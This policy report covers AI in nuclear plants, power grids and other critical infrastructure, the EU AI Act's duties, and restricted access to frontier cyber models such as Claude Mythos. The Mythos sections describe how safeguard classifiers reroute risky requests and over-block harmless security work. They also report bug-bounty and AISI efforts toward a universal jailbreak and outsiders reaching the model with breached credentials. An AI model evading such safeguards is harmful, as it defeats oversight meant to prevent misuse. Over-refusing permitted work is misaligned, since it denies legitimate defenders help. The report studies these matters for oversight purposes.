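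An AI tool that only analyses maintenance data, outside the reactor, can still make a nuclear plant less safe, and this harm is easy to overlook. The regulators imagine AI that studies a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which causes more reactor shutdowns and puts extra demands on the safety systems.

The regulators write that no method exists to quantify how often an AI component will fail. They also consider testing alone unable to provide significant assurance that an AI system is safe, since most such systems are too complex. They prefer to rely on the equipment around the AI. If a conventional system allows only safe outputs, the plant may not need to trust the AI much.

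Limiting an AI's outputs works well when engineers can say which outputs are safe. It is harder when safety depends on the circumstances, or when the danger is that the AI will fail to act. For example, a limit would not help if a camera system missed a fire. The regulators use a similar system to illustrate another problem. A model trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building may do badly in a room of safety equipment, where conditions are different.

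They also consider some failures tolerable. For example, workers handle radioactive material through gloves fitted into a sealed box. A robot could do this instead, and the small risk that its AI damages the box may be worth taking to reduce the workers' radiation dose. The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance in any of the three countries.

ONR has tried out some of these ideas in regulatory sandboxes, where regulators and companies work through a proposed use before anyone applies to deploy it. The first, in 2023, covered a robotic glovebox and the use of AI in judging whether structures are sound (ONR, *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot*, 2023). Participants worked with a mock safety case, and the regulators found "limited established relevant good practice" for judging AI (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators consider application of AI in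 nuclear sector*).

The second sandbox lasted seven months and involved more than 20 people from ten organisations, including the companies responsible for the Hinkley Point C and Sellafield sites. It examined two uses of AI that classifies images or video. ONR had originally suggested using AI to read X-rays of welds and sort nuclear waste, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation*.

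ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with UK rules. These set goals and leave the methods to the operator, which must show it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. ONR adds that a plant may need extra protection when it first uses AI, until staff understand the risks better. The main lessons concerned the skills companies and inspectors need, how to provide assurance for AI, and how AI fits into a plant's safety case.

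The sandbox is useful but fairly weak evidence, because sandboxes consist mostly of discussion and no plant had to run the AI or defend it to a sceptical inspector. A government innovation fund paid for the project, and one of the project's stated aims was to accelerate deployment. ONR will have a separate team decide on any real application, which is a sensible safeguard. It also plans to review in a year how the two uses have developed (ONR, 2026), which should show more clearly whether the exercise helped.

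The NRC's review, which began in June 2023 and covered its regulations and more than 500 guides, reached a similar conclusion to ONR's. The NRC says the resulting October 2024 report found the existing framework generally sufficient, though more guidance might help in some areas. Since then the NRC has worked with French and German organisations on using language processing in regulators' own work, such as classifying reports of plant incidents. This may help the NRC spot patterns, but it will not establish what evidence a plant needs for AI in a control room.

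A long-standing NRC rule lets US nuclear plants make many changes without prior approval if, among other conditions, the change raises the likelihood that important safety equipment will malfunction by no more than a minimal amount. A plant that cannot estimate how often its AI will fail may struggle to show that adding it meets this condition, unless conventional equipment separates the AI from anything important.

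### Are the existing rules enough?

The case for leaving the grid rules alone is similar to the conclusion of the NRC and ONR. NERC's standards require results and apply to any technology, so operators that use AI must still meet them. Rules about particular kinds of model would soon be out of date. They could also delay tools that could help CAISO's staff, who receive some 700 new requests a day.

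A supplier can change the model behind an approved product without anyone at the utility noticing. Staff may then see different recommendations even though the baseline that CIP-010 requires the utility to record hasn't changed. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities, points out that such a change may never enter the utility's approval process. The same can happen when a supplier turns on a new feature or an employee connects an approved tool to another data source. The FDA's change plans for medical devices address this problem by requiring the manufacturer to test each new version against the old one.

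The 15-minute test may also exclude a tool that reviews tomorrow's maintenance from the CIP standards, because its errors take hours to affect the grid. By then the mistake may be part of the operating plan, and the staff on duty may have few good options. Local distribution networks are mostly outside NERC's authority, so any rules there depend on the state.

An AI tool could be perfectly secure against hackers and still give bad advice. The operating standards penalise a company for overloading its lines, but generally after the fact.

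The existing rules are probably enough for forecasts and document searches, because staff can check the output and errors usually do limited harm. For recommendations, the rules need a small addition. NERC could make the model version, its instructions and its data sources part of the CIP-010 baseline, so that a change to any of them would trigger a new test. Utilities can already require suppliers by contract to announce each update and keep the old version available while the utility replays recorded days through the new one.

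Direct control by AI deserves a stricter rule. The EU already goes further than the US here by treating AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk. FERC could order NERC to require simulator results, a period in shadow mode and a tested fallback before AI acts on the main grid by itself. Such a rule would be a small burden now, while hardly anyone wants to give AI this control. It would be harder to introduce once operators depended on the AI and had fewer staff who could run the grid without it.

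## The EU AI Act and legal duties before deployment

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require companies to test and document some infrastructure AI before they sell it. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for AI that helps run services such as electricity and water, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, a company that sells AI to a power network will normally decide for itself whether it has complied.

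Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. This is usually a supplier, but a utility that builds its own AI also counts. A utility that uses an AI system is a "deployer" under the Act and has fewer duties.

### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk

The strict duties apply only to high-risk systems. Point 2 of the Act's Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Digital infrastructure includes data centres and cloud services. Railways, ports and hospitals are not on this list, though other parts of the Act cover some of the AI they use.

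Recital 55 in the Act's preamble gives two examples of safety components: systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. It excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so a tool that only monitors a utility's network for intruders is not high-risk.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or better performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier can't avoid the rules just by calling a dangerous product an efficiency tool.

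In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines, with examples, on which AI systems are high-risk. Software that monitors how load is distributed on a power grid is high-risk, but software that optimises a digital network is not, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that human involvement does not exempt a system, so a tool that only advises control room staff can still be high-risk. The guidelines will not be binding, and the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

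A system on the Annex III list can avoid being classed as high-risk if it does only a minor task, such as preparing material for a person's decision, and poses no significant risk. The supplier must then write down its reasoning and register the system. But a supplier that decides its product is not a safety component has neither duty, so the authorities may never hear of the product.

### AI in regulated products

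Medical devices, cars and aircraft already have their own safety laws, and the Act treats AI in them differently.

| Where the AI is | Example | Who assesses it before sale | When the AI duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed infrastructure | Software that prevents overloads on a power network | The supplier | December 2, 2027 |
| Products whose safety laws work alongside the Act | A diagnostic program | Usually a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has approved | August 2, 2028 |
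| Products that mostly stay under their own laws | Cars, aircraft, trains, machinery | Depends on the sector's law | When the sector's law takes them in; for machinery, by August 2, 2028 |

EU device law already requires an outside assessor for most diagnostic software. That assessor will check the AI requirements at the same time, so the maker does not need a second procedure. The European Union lets existing device assessors start checking AI requirements if they have shown the necessary competence, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must say which of the Act's requirements it will relax because a product law already gives equal protection.

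### The duties, applied to a city's power network

Suppose a company sells load-control AI to a city's electricity network. When demand on a cold evening could exceed the 40 megawatts that a substation can supply, the AI briefly turns down heat pumps and car chargers. Its purpose is to prevent an overload that could damage equipment and black out a district, so it is a safety component.

The company also sells a cheaper version that only moves car charging to hours when power costs less. This version is probably high-risk too, even though it looks like an efficiency tool. If a fault switched on 10,000 7-kilowatt chargers at once, they would draw 70 megawatts, and the resulting blackout could endanger people who rely on medical equipment at home.

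The supplier's first duty is to manage risk by identifying foreseeable dangers, reducing them, and testing the system against measures and thresholds it set beforehand. The AI might reduce load too little, cut heating to a frail person, or bring every device back at once. A conventional controller could deal with the last danger by restoring the devices gradually.

The training data must suit the place where the operator will use the system. Data from a city that heats its homes with gas would be a poor basis for this product, because electricity demand there rises much less in cold weather.

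The system must also log its activity automatically. The logs should show sensor readings, the AI's commands and any staff overrides. The supplier and the operator must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is short for problems that occur in winter, since an engineer investigating an overload in January may want to compare it with one from the previous winter.

To allow human oversight, the supplier must design the system so that staff can understand its limits, override it and stop it. If the AI acts within seconds, nobody can approve each command, so oversight would mostly mean setting limits in advance and watching the results. The Act warns that people may trust automated output too much, but it does not specifically require drills to test whether staff notice bad decisions.

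The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the supplier must state in the instructions. The supplier must also protect the system against tampering with its training data and against inputs designed to cause errors. The Act sets no minimum score, so if a supplier states that its AI prevents 95% of overloads, the Act does not settle whether that is enough.

The supplier then carries out the conformity assessment itself, without any outsider taking part. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the product as those documents describe. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which indicates to buyers that the product meets EU rules.

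Suppliers must register high-risk AI systems for critical infrastructure nationally, but must enter most other high-risk systems in an EU database, much of which is public. National registration may keep useful details from attackers, though it makes it harder for a network operator in one country to learn what others are using.

After the sale, the supplier must monitor how the system performs. It can retrain the AI without a new assessment if it planned the change in the original assessment. It needs a new assessment if an unplanned change affects compliance, or if any change gives the system a purpose that the original assessment did not cover. The supplier's change plan resembles those that the FDA approves for medical devices, except that no outsider has to approve it.

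The supplier must also report serious incidents to the national authority. The usual deadline is 15 days, or 10 if someone died, but it is two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. That phrase comes from the Act's definition of a serious incident, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A supplier could argue that a six-hour blackout was reversible because the power came back. It would still have to report a blackout that seriously harmed people, property or the environment, but it would have longer to do so. The Commission should make clear that the two-day deadline applies to large blackouts even if they are temporary.

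The city's network must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the AI, and tell the supplier about serious incidents. If the supplier uses another company's AI model, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier will get. But the developer of a general-purpose AI system doesn't have to help companies that adapt it for high-risk work if it clearly specifies that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

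### Why suppliers assess themselves

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only systems on the Annex III list that may need an outside assessor. According to the Act's original preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, professional certifiers had experience mainly with product safety, and other AI posed different risks. The EU therefore limited outside assessment, at least at first.

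There are other reasons to let suppliers assess their own systems. An outside assessor may know a lot about AI but nothing about a particular city's substations, and the network's own engineers can insist on a trial before they buy. Outside assessment also costs money and takes time, which could keep a small supplier with a good product out of the market. If a supplier doesn't assess its system properly, the national authority can demand its documents, order a recall and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

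A supplier has a financial interest in passing its own product. Boeing misjudged how dangerous a failure of its 737 MAX flight-control software would be, and the mistake spared it extra work. Fines may deter deliberate cheating, but they do little to stop a company from sincerely underestimating a risk. A small utility may also lack the engineers to challenge the supplier's claims. Oddly, a program that reads medical scans usually needs an outside assessor, while one that could cut power to a whole district does not.

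The lack of technical standards makes self-assessment harder to defend. Harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into specific ones, and a supplier that follows them is legally presumed to have complied. A biometrics supplier may skip outside assessment only if it has applied such standards. The European Union sets a similar condition for manufacturers whose product safety law allows self-assessment. A supplier of infrastructure AI may assess itself even where no standard exists, so it can set the threshold for passing its own assessment.

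Self-assessment is reasonable for AI that gives staff advice they have time to check. AI that acts on a power network by itself should get an outside assessment, at least until the standards are ready. The Commission could require this for infrastructure AI without a new law, because the Act lets it extend the biometrics procedure to the rest of the Annex III list. It must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough assessors.

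### Sandboxes and trials in live services

A supplier that wants evidence from real use has two options before it sells a high-risk system. The first is a regulatory sandbox, where it develops and tests the system under a plan it has agreed with the authorities. The UK's nuclear sandbox consisted mostly of discussion, but an EU sandbox can include tests in a live service. The authority can stop the tests if it finds a serious risk that the supplier can't reduce. At the end, the authority writes a report that the supplier can use to support its conformity assessment. A supplier that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaking the Act during the tests, though it remains liable for any damage.

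Every EU country must have access to a working sandbox by August 2, 2027, a year later than the original deadline. Spain began a pilot early and chose 12 high-risk systems for it in 2025. Its AI agency later published compliance guides that drew on the work. The guides may help other suppliers understand the rules, but they are not evidence that systems that have gone through a sandbox are safer in service.

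The second option is a trial in real conditions outside a sandbox. The supplier sends a plan to the national authority, and in many countries it may start the trial if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. The trial can last six months and be extended once for up to six more. Participants normally have to give informed consent, which in the load-control example could mean asking every household whose heating the AI adjusts.

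Staff must also be able to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. They can turn a heat pump back on but can't undo damage to a transformer, so the supplier would have to start by having the AI only give advice, or by letting it act only within limits that conventional equipment enforces.

Six months may also be too short, because serious overloads are rare. Those caused by heating mostly happen in winter, so the supplier might learn almost nothing from a summer trial.

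The 2026 amendments let countries allow similar trials for cars, aircraft and trains. The European Union did not require decisions in these trials to be reversible, presumably because a driverless car's failure to brake cannot be undone. These trials depend more on the limits that the authority and the company agree on beforehand.

Both options are voluntary, and neither leads to the kind of staged permission that California gives driverless cars. A supplier that passes its own assessment can sell load-control AI to every network in the EU at once. The city could still write stages into the contract, for example by starting with one substation and adding others after each winter without a serious error.

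### The delay and the missing standards

The high-risk duties for infrastructure were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but were delayed by 16 months. Those for regulated products were delayed by a year. The European Union blamed the delays on late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessors.

The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, was ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes how it expects a company to organise its quality management. The standard took legal effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It can help the load-control supplier organise its testing, but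 it applies to every sector and sets no limit on how many overloads the supplier's AI may miss.

The standards process has also drawn criticism for secrecy. In late November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because the standards will settle many questions the Act leaves open.

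Some delay was reasonable, since suppliers would otherwise have had to guess what the authorities would accept. The exemption for older systems is harder to justify. If the supplier sells one copy of its load-control system before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties. It loses the exemption only if it significantly changes the design, which discourages it from improving the product. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but systems for private networks have no such deadline, and those networks may keep their control equipment for many years. The city can protect itself by requiring compliance in its contract, whatever the date of the first sale.

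### Who supervises

Each EU country appoints at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems after they go on sale. Germany's government picked the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates electricity and gas networks, while Italy gave the job to its national cybersecurity agency. An energy regulator is better placed to judge whether a load-control system might cause a blackout, and a cybersecurity agency should be better at judging whether someone could hijack it, so each will probably need help from specialists in the other field.

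The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and often also the systems that a developer builds on its own model. The European Union made an exception for infrastructure, so if the developer of a frontier model used it to build a load-control system, the AI Office would oversee the model and the national authority would oversee the system. They would have to share information, because a change to the model could alter how the system behaves on the grid.

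## Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that it would not release its frontier model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It had concluded that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Through an effort called Project Glasswing, it would give the model first to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers gained the same ability. Anthropic restricted the model on its own initiative, whereas public bodies decide whether an airliner or a new medical device may go into use.

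Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples of flaws the model found. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these by the time of the announcement. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check later that Anthropic had the details in April.

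### From 50 partners to open applications

News reports disagree about how many organisations took part. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) gives a total of about 40, apparently leaving out the launch partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the first group at roughly 50 and the expansion at about 150 more, for a total of about 200. Anthropic announced the expansion on June 2, though some accounts date it to May.

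| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | Roughly 50 organisations, mostly in technology and finance |
| June 2 | Glasswing extended | About 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare |
| June 9 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public got Fable 5, with safeguards; Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 |
| August 21 | Mythos 5 inside security products | Business customers, who receive its findings but cannot question it directly |
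| October 6 | Three tiers of access | Any security team or researcher who passes the checks |
| October 8 | Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Security and engineering firms that protect infrastructure |

Anthropic released version 5.1 of both models in September and 5.2 in November.

For most partners in the June group, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This favours companies whose software runs in many places. A company that sells pump controllers to thousands of towns might qualify, but a single town's water utility would not.

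Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 and $40 for the current version, so cost is now less of an obstacle.

The August step introduced a different kind of access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the main danger comes from letting users direct the model. A product can instead run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a list of flaws and suggested patches, so the customer cannot ask it for an attack. This is a stricter form of the structured access that Toby Shevlane proposed in 2022, and it suits utilities that want their software checked but have no security researchers.

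### How the public version handles a risky request

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When a user sends Fable 5 a request, separate AI systems called classifiers check it for cybersecurity work, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If a classifier flags the request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice.

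Anthropic reported at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, an average that includes users who never ask about security. An engineer checking a water utility's network would presumably trigger the classifiers much more often. Anthropic admitted that it had set them to catch some harmless requests. In October its public models still blocked most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

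In early tests with its safeguards on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests tried to evade the safeguards. Outsiders did try in a bug bounty that ran to more than 1,000 hours, but they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing such tricks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them. To help with this, it keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days.

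On June 2 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it said its own safeguards were ready and went ahead with the release. It had been working on them for months, so this may be less of a reversal than it looks, but the company was judging its own work and had a commercial interest in releasing the models. The Commerce Department then issued an export order, and Anthropic withdrew both models for most of the rest of June.

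### Who can use the restricted models

Until October, Anthropic mostly chose its Mythos users itself. Security teams can now apply for access, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what each tier permits.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
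| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations that do offensive testing | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids or flight software | Organisations that test such systems | 25 | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Running a power station doesn't by itself qualify a new applicant for this tier, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most infrastructure operators. An applicant for the top tier must prove it has authority to test critical systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. The US government takes part in the review.

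The conditions get stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, an organisation must use multi-factor login and replace its access keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, it must also require background checks, use company-controlled devices and limit outgoing network connections. A utility's own red team must show that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation.

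These rules are sensible for a dangerous tool, but a water utility that still has controllers online with default passwords is unlikely to replace its keys every week. It can hire a security firm instead. The firm needs separate approval to use Mythos for clients, its staff must review the results, and the client never sees the model's raw output.

The 30-day retention rule is also a problem for infrastructure operators, who may have to send sensitive network diagrams or control software. Anthropic says it logs all human access to the data and deletes nearly all of it on time. It is preparing a system that would keep the data in the customer's own cloud storage, which would suit a grid operator better.

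### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI began by admitting more people. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April, a week after Glasswing began, it added higher tiers, the highest of which gave users access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security tasks. OpenAI also gave the model to US and UK government testers to examine its abilities and safeguards.

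OpenAI illustrates the difference between its ordinary and trusted versions with a request for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw, which a defender may need to check that a patch works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 flags or refuses the request and invites the user to apply for trusted access. The trusted version is meant to help with such work in an authorised test environment. An attacker could make the same request, so OpenAI has to judge the user more than the request. It therefore may limit its more permissive models where it cannot see how people use them, for example when a customer keeps no record of its requests or reaches the model through another company's platform.

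The two companies' access policies have since become more alike. Anthropic now lets individual researchers apply for Mythos, while OpenAI has become more cautious with its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it released on November 5 to a small number of approved customers (Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), an entry in a software directory, says that customers need OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity access and then a further approval for this model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that a researcher sets. This matters on a live network, where an AI agent that strays beyond the agreed machines could disrupt services that aren't part of the test.

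### Doubts about what Mythos can do

Anthropic had a commercial reason to emphasise how dangerous its model was, and outsiders questioned some of the evidence. In an Anthropic test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview ran its own code in 72.4% of attempts. An independent security researcher pointed out that the target was an imitation of Firefox with some protections removed, and that Mythos had been given the flaws, which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, and without them Mythos succeeded less than 5% of the time.

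This criticism of the headline figure is fair, but it concerns exploiting flaws. The evidence that Mythos can find them is better. Two weeks after the launch, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, announced that it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 security flaws in the real browser.

In another test, all eight open models that the testers tried could identify one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, including a model that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. This suggests that Mythos was less exceptional than Anthropic implied, and that part of its ability was already cheap and public in April, when Anthropic was restricting access. The test is weak evidence that small models could replace Mythos, because recognising a flaw that somebody has already located is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, and building a working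 attack is harder still.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic justifies restricted access as a head start, "a window of time" in which defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar model. A defender benefits only if it can find a flaw, write a patch and install it in that time.

The argument works well for a browser, because Mozilla can send a patch to most users within days. Suppose a maker of industrial controllers found a flaw in May and finished a patch in July, but a power plant that uses the controller had no planned outage until March 2027. If attackers got a similar model in December, the plant would be exposed to attacks using that model for three months. Publishing the patch could make the plant less safe in the meantime, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

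Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, but far fewer had been fixed by September. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Bloomberg News reported that members of a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. They used details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training work to AI developers. Every new partner adds accounts through which outsiders could reach a restricted model. The October rules on short-lived keys and managed devices should make stolen credentials less useful. The unauthorized access was less serious than a leak of the model itself would have been, because Anthropic can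 close an account on its own servers but could not recall a copy.

Publicly available models were catching up too. By early October, Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 5.5 to the public. Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 scores higher on two cybersecurity tests than Mythos 5.1, which was then about five weeks old. The safeguards on Anthropic's public models therefore now matter at least as much as its decision about who may use Mythos.

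Open-weight models have no such protection, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If one of them published its model's weights, attackers would have a capable model that nobody could monitor or withdraw.

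The early end of that forecast fell at the start of December 2026. If the head start ended then, the first partners had about eight months. The power, water and healthcare organisations that joined in June had six at most, and a utility that had to wait until October to apply for Mythos had less than two months. The organisations slowest to make repairs generally had the least time. Eight months was probably useful for browsers and cloud services, and releasing the model to everyone in April would have given defenders no head start. But few plants could have found flaws, patched them and installed the patches in the time they had.

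The small-model test is somewhat reassuring. If different models tend to find the same flaws, each flaw a Glasswing partner fixes is one fewer for an attacker with another model to find, even after the head start ends.

### Who was left out

The first group contained few companies that make or run operational technology. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reports that suppliers and their industry groups complained at meetings in the spring, according to four anonymous sources. American Water, one of the largest US water utilities, discussed Mythos with the White House's cyber office. Around the same time, Iran-backed hackers were disrupting US infrastructure by attacking equipment from Rockwell Automation.

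European banks also complained that they had no access, while several large American banks were testing the model. The French developer Mistral began building its own model in response. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, nevertheless praised Anthropic for limiting access. The June extension partly addressed the complaint, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among the new users (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026)). A European grid operator that wants Specialized Access must still go through a review involving the US government.

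Small utilities and rural hospitals lack the staff to use such a model. CISA, the federal agency that would normally help them, had lost resources over the previous year, and the government was in a dispute with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). S&P Global reports that a June 2 executive order directed federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools.

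Anthropic also promised up to $15 million in credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $100,000 for each of the smaller ones, according to StateScoop. If every recipient got $100,000, the credits would cover 150 governments, while the United States has about 90,000 local governments. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September, commits $1 billion worldwide to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services.

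The complaint about equipment suppliers seems stronger than the one about small utilities. A town's water utility usually cannot see or change the code in its controllers, but the manufacturer can fix it and offer the patch to every customer. Giving Mythos to the manufacturer early would therefore have helped more people than giving it to the town. A small utility is more likely to need someone to change its default passwords and take its devices off the internet, which doesn't require a frontier model.

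Another question is who should decide which defenders get access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, and profit from doing so. A security firm without access may lose business to one that has it. The companies can reply that they see the misuse first and that somebody has to check applicants. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this work, but Anthropic still runs the programme and makes the rules.

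On October 8 Anthropic started its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which goes further towards addressing industry's complaints. It provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to 11 founding partners, including Rockwell, Hitachi and the OT security firms Dragos and Nozomi Networks. The partners will look for and fix flaws in their customers' systems. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that Anthropic is starting with a small group to learn what works, and acknowledges that infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix".

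Working through suppliers and security firms makes sense because they know the equipment and already have contracts with the operators. But Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that Anthropic had not specified whether partners would get the models free or who would pay for the computing. It was also unclear how the partners would test and install fixes without interrupting the power or water supply.

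## The US review of frontier models before release

In April 2026 Anthropic decided by itself who could use Mythos. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites but does not require developers to show their most capable models to the government before outside partners get them. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different legal power against two Anthropic models, and the company shut them off for every customer. Critics now argue that the United States in effect licenses frontier models.

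### What the order asks of developers

The review comes from section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), to give the order its full title. It has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides. The decision depends on a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of the model's cyber abilities. The director consults CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
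3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. News reports often omit this detail. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, mentions only that companies share previews before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to power companies on September 1 and to everyone on November 1, the government could have it from August 2, and the power companies would have two months to find and fix flaws before the public got it. The order sets no length for that second period,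 although it helps operators most. If a developer skips the partners and releases the model directly to the public, the order does not make clear when the government's access should begin.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that hands over its model two days ahead would still comply with the order. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A month is probably enough to run existing tests, but too short to design new ones for a model with unexpected abilities.

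The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. It does not test whether a model would run a pumping station safely, so a utility can't treat the NSA's review as a reason to connect the model to its plant.

The order also sets no standard that a model must meet before release. If government testers find that a model can break into grid software, the developer may still release it on schedule. Under section 3(c), section 3 cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". However, that limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the agencies' other legal powers, one of which the Commerce Department used in June.

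The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the time is too short. It adds that federal systems holding details of many frontier models would be an attractive target for hackers. The order provides no new money for the work.

### The unpublished framework

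The order gave the agencies until August 1 to turn these steps into a working framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies on August 4. The White House has not published the text, and most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings and spoke to the news site Axios.

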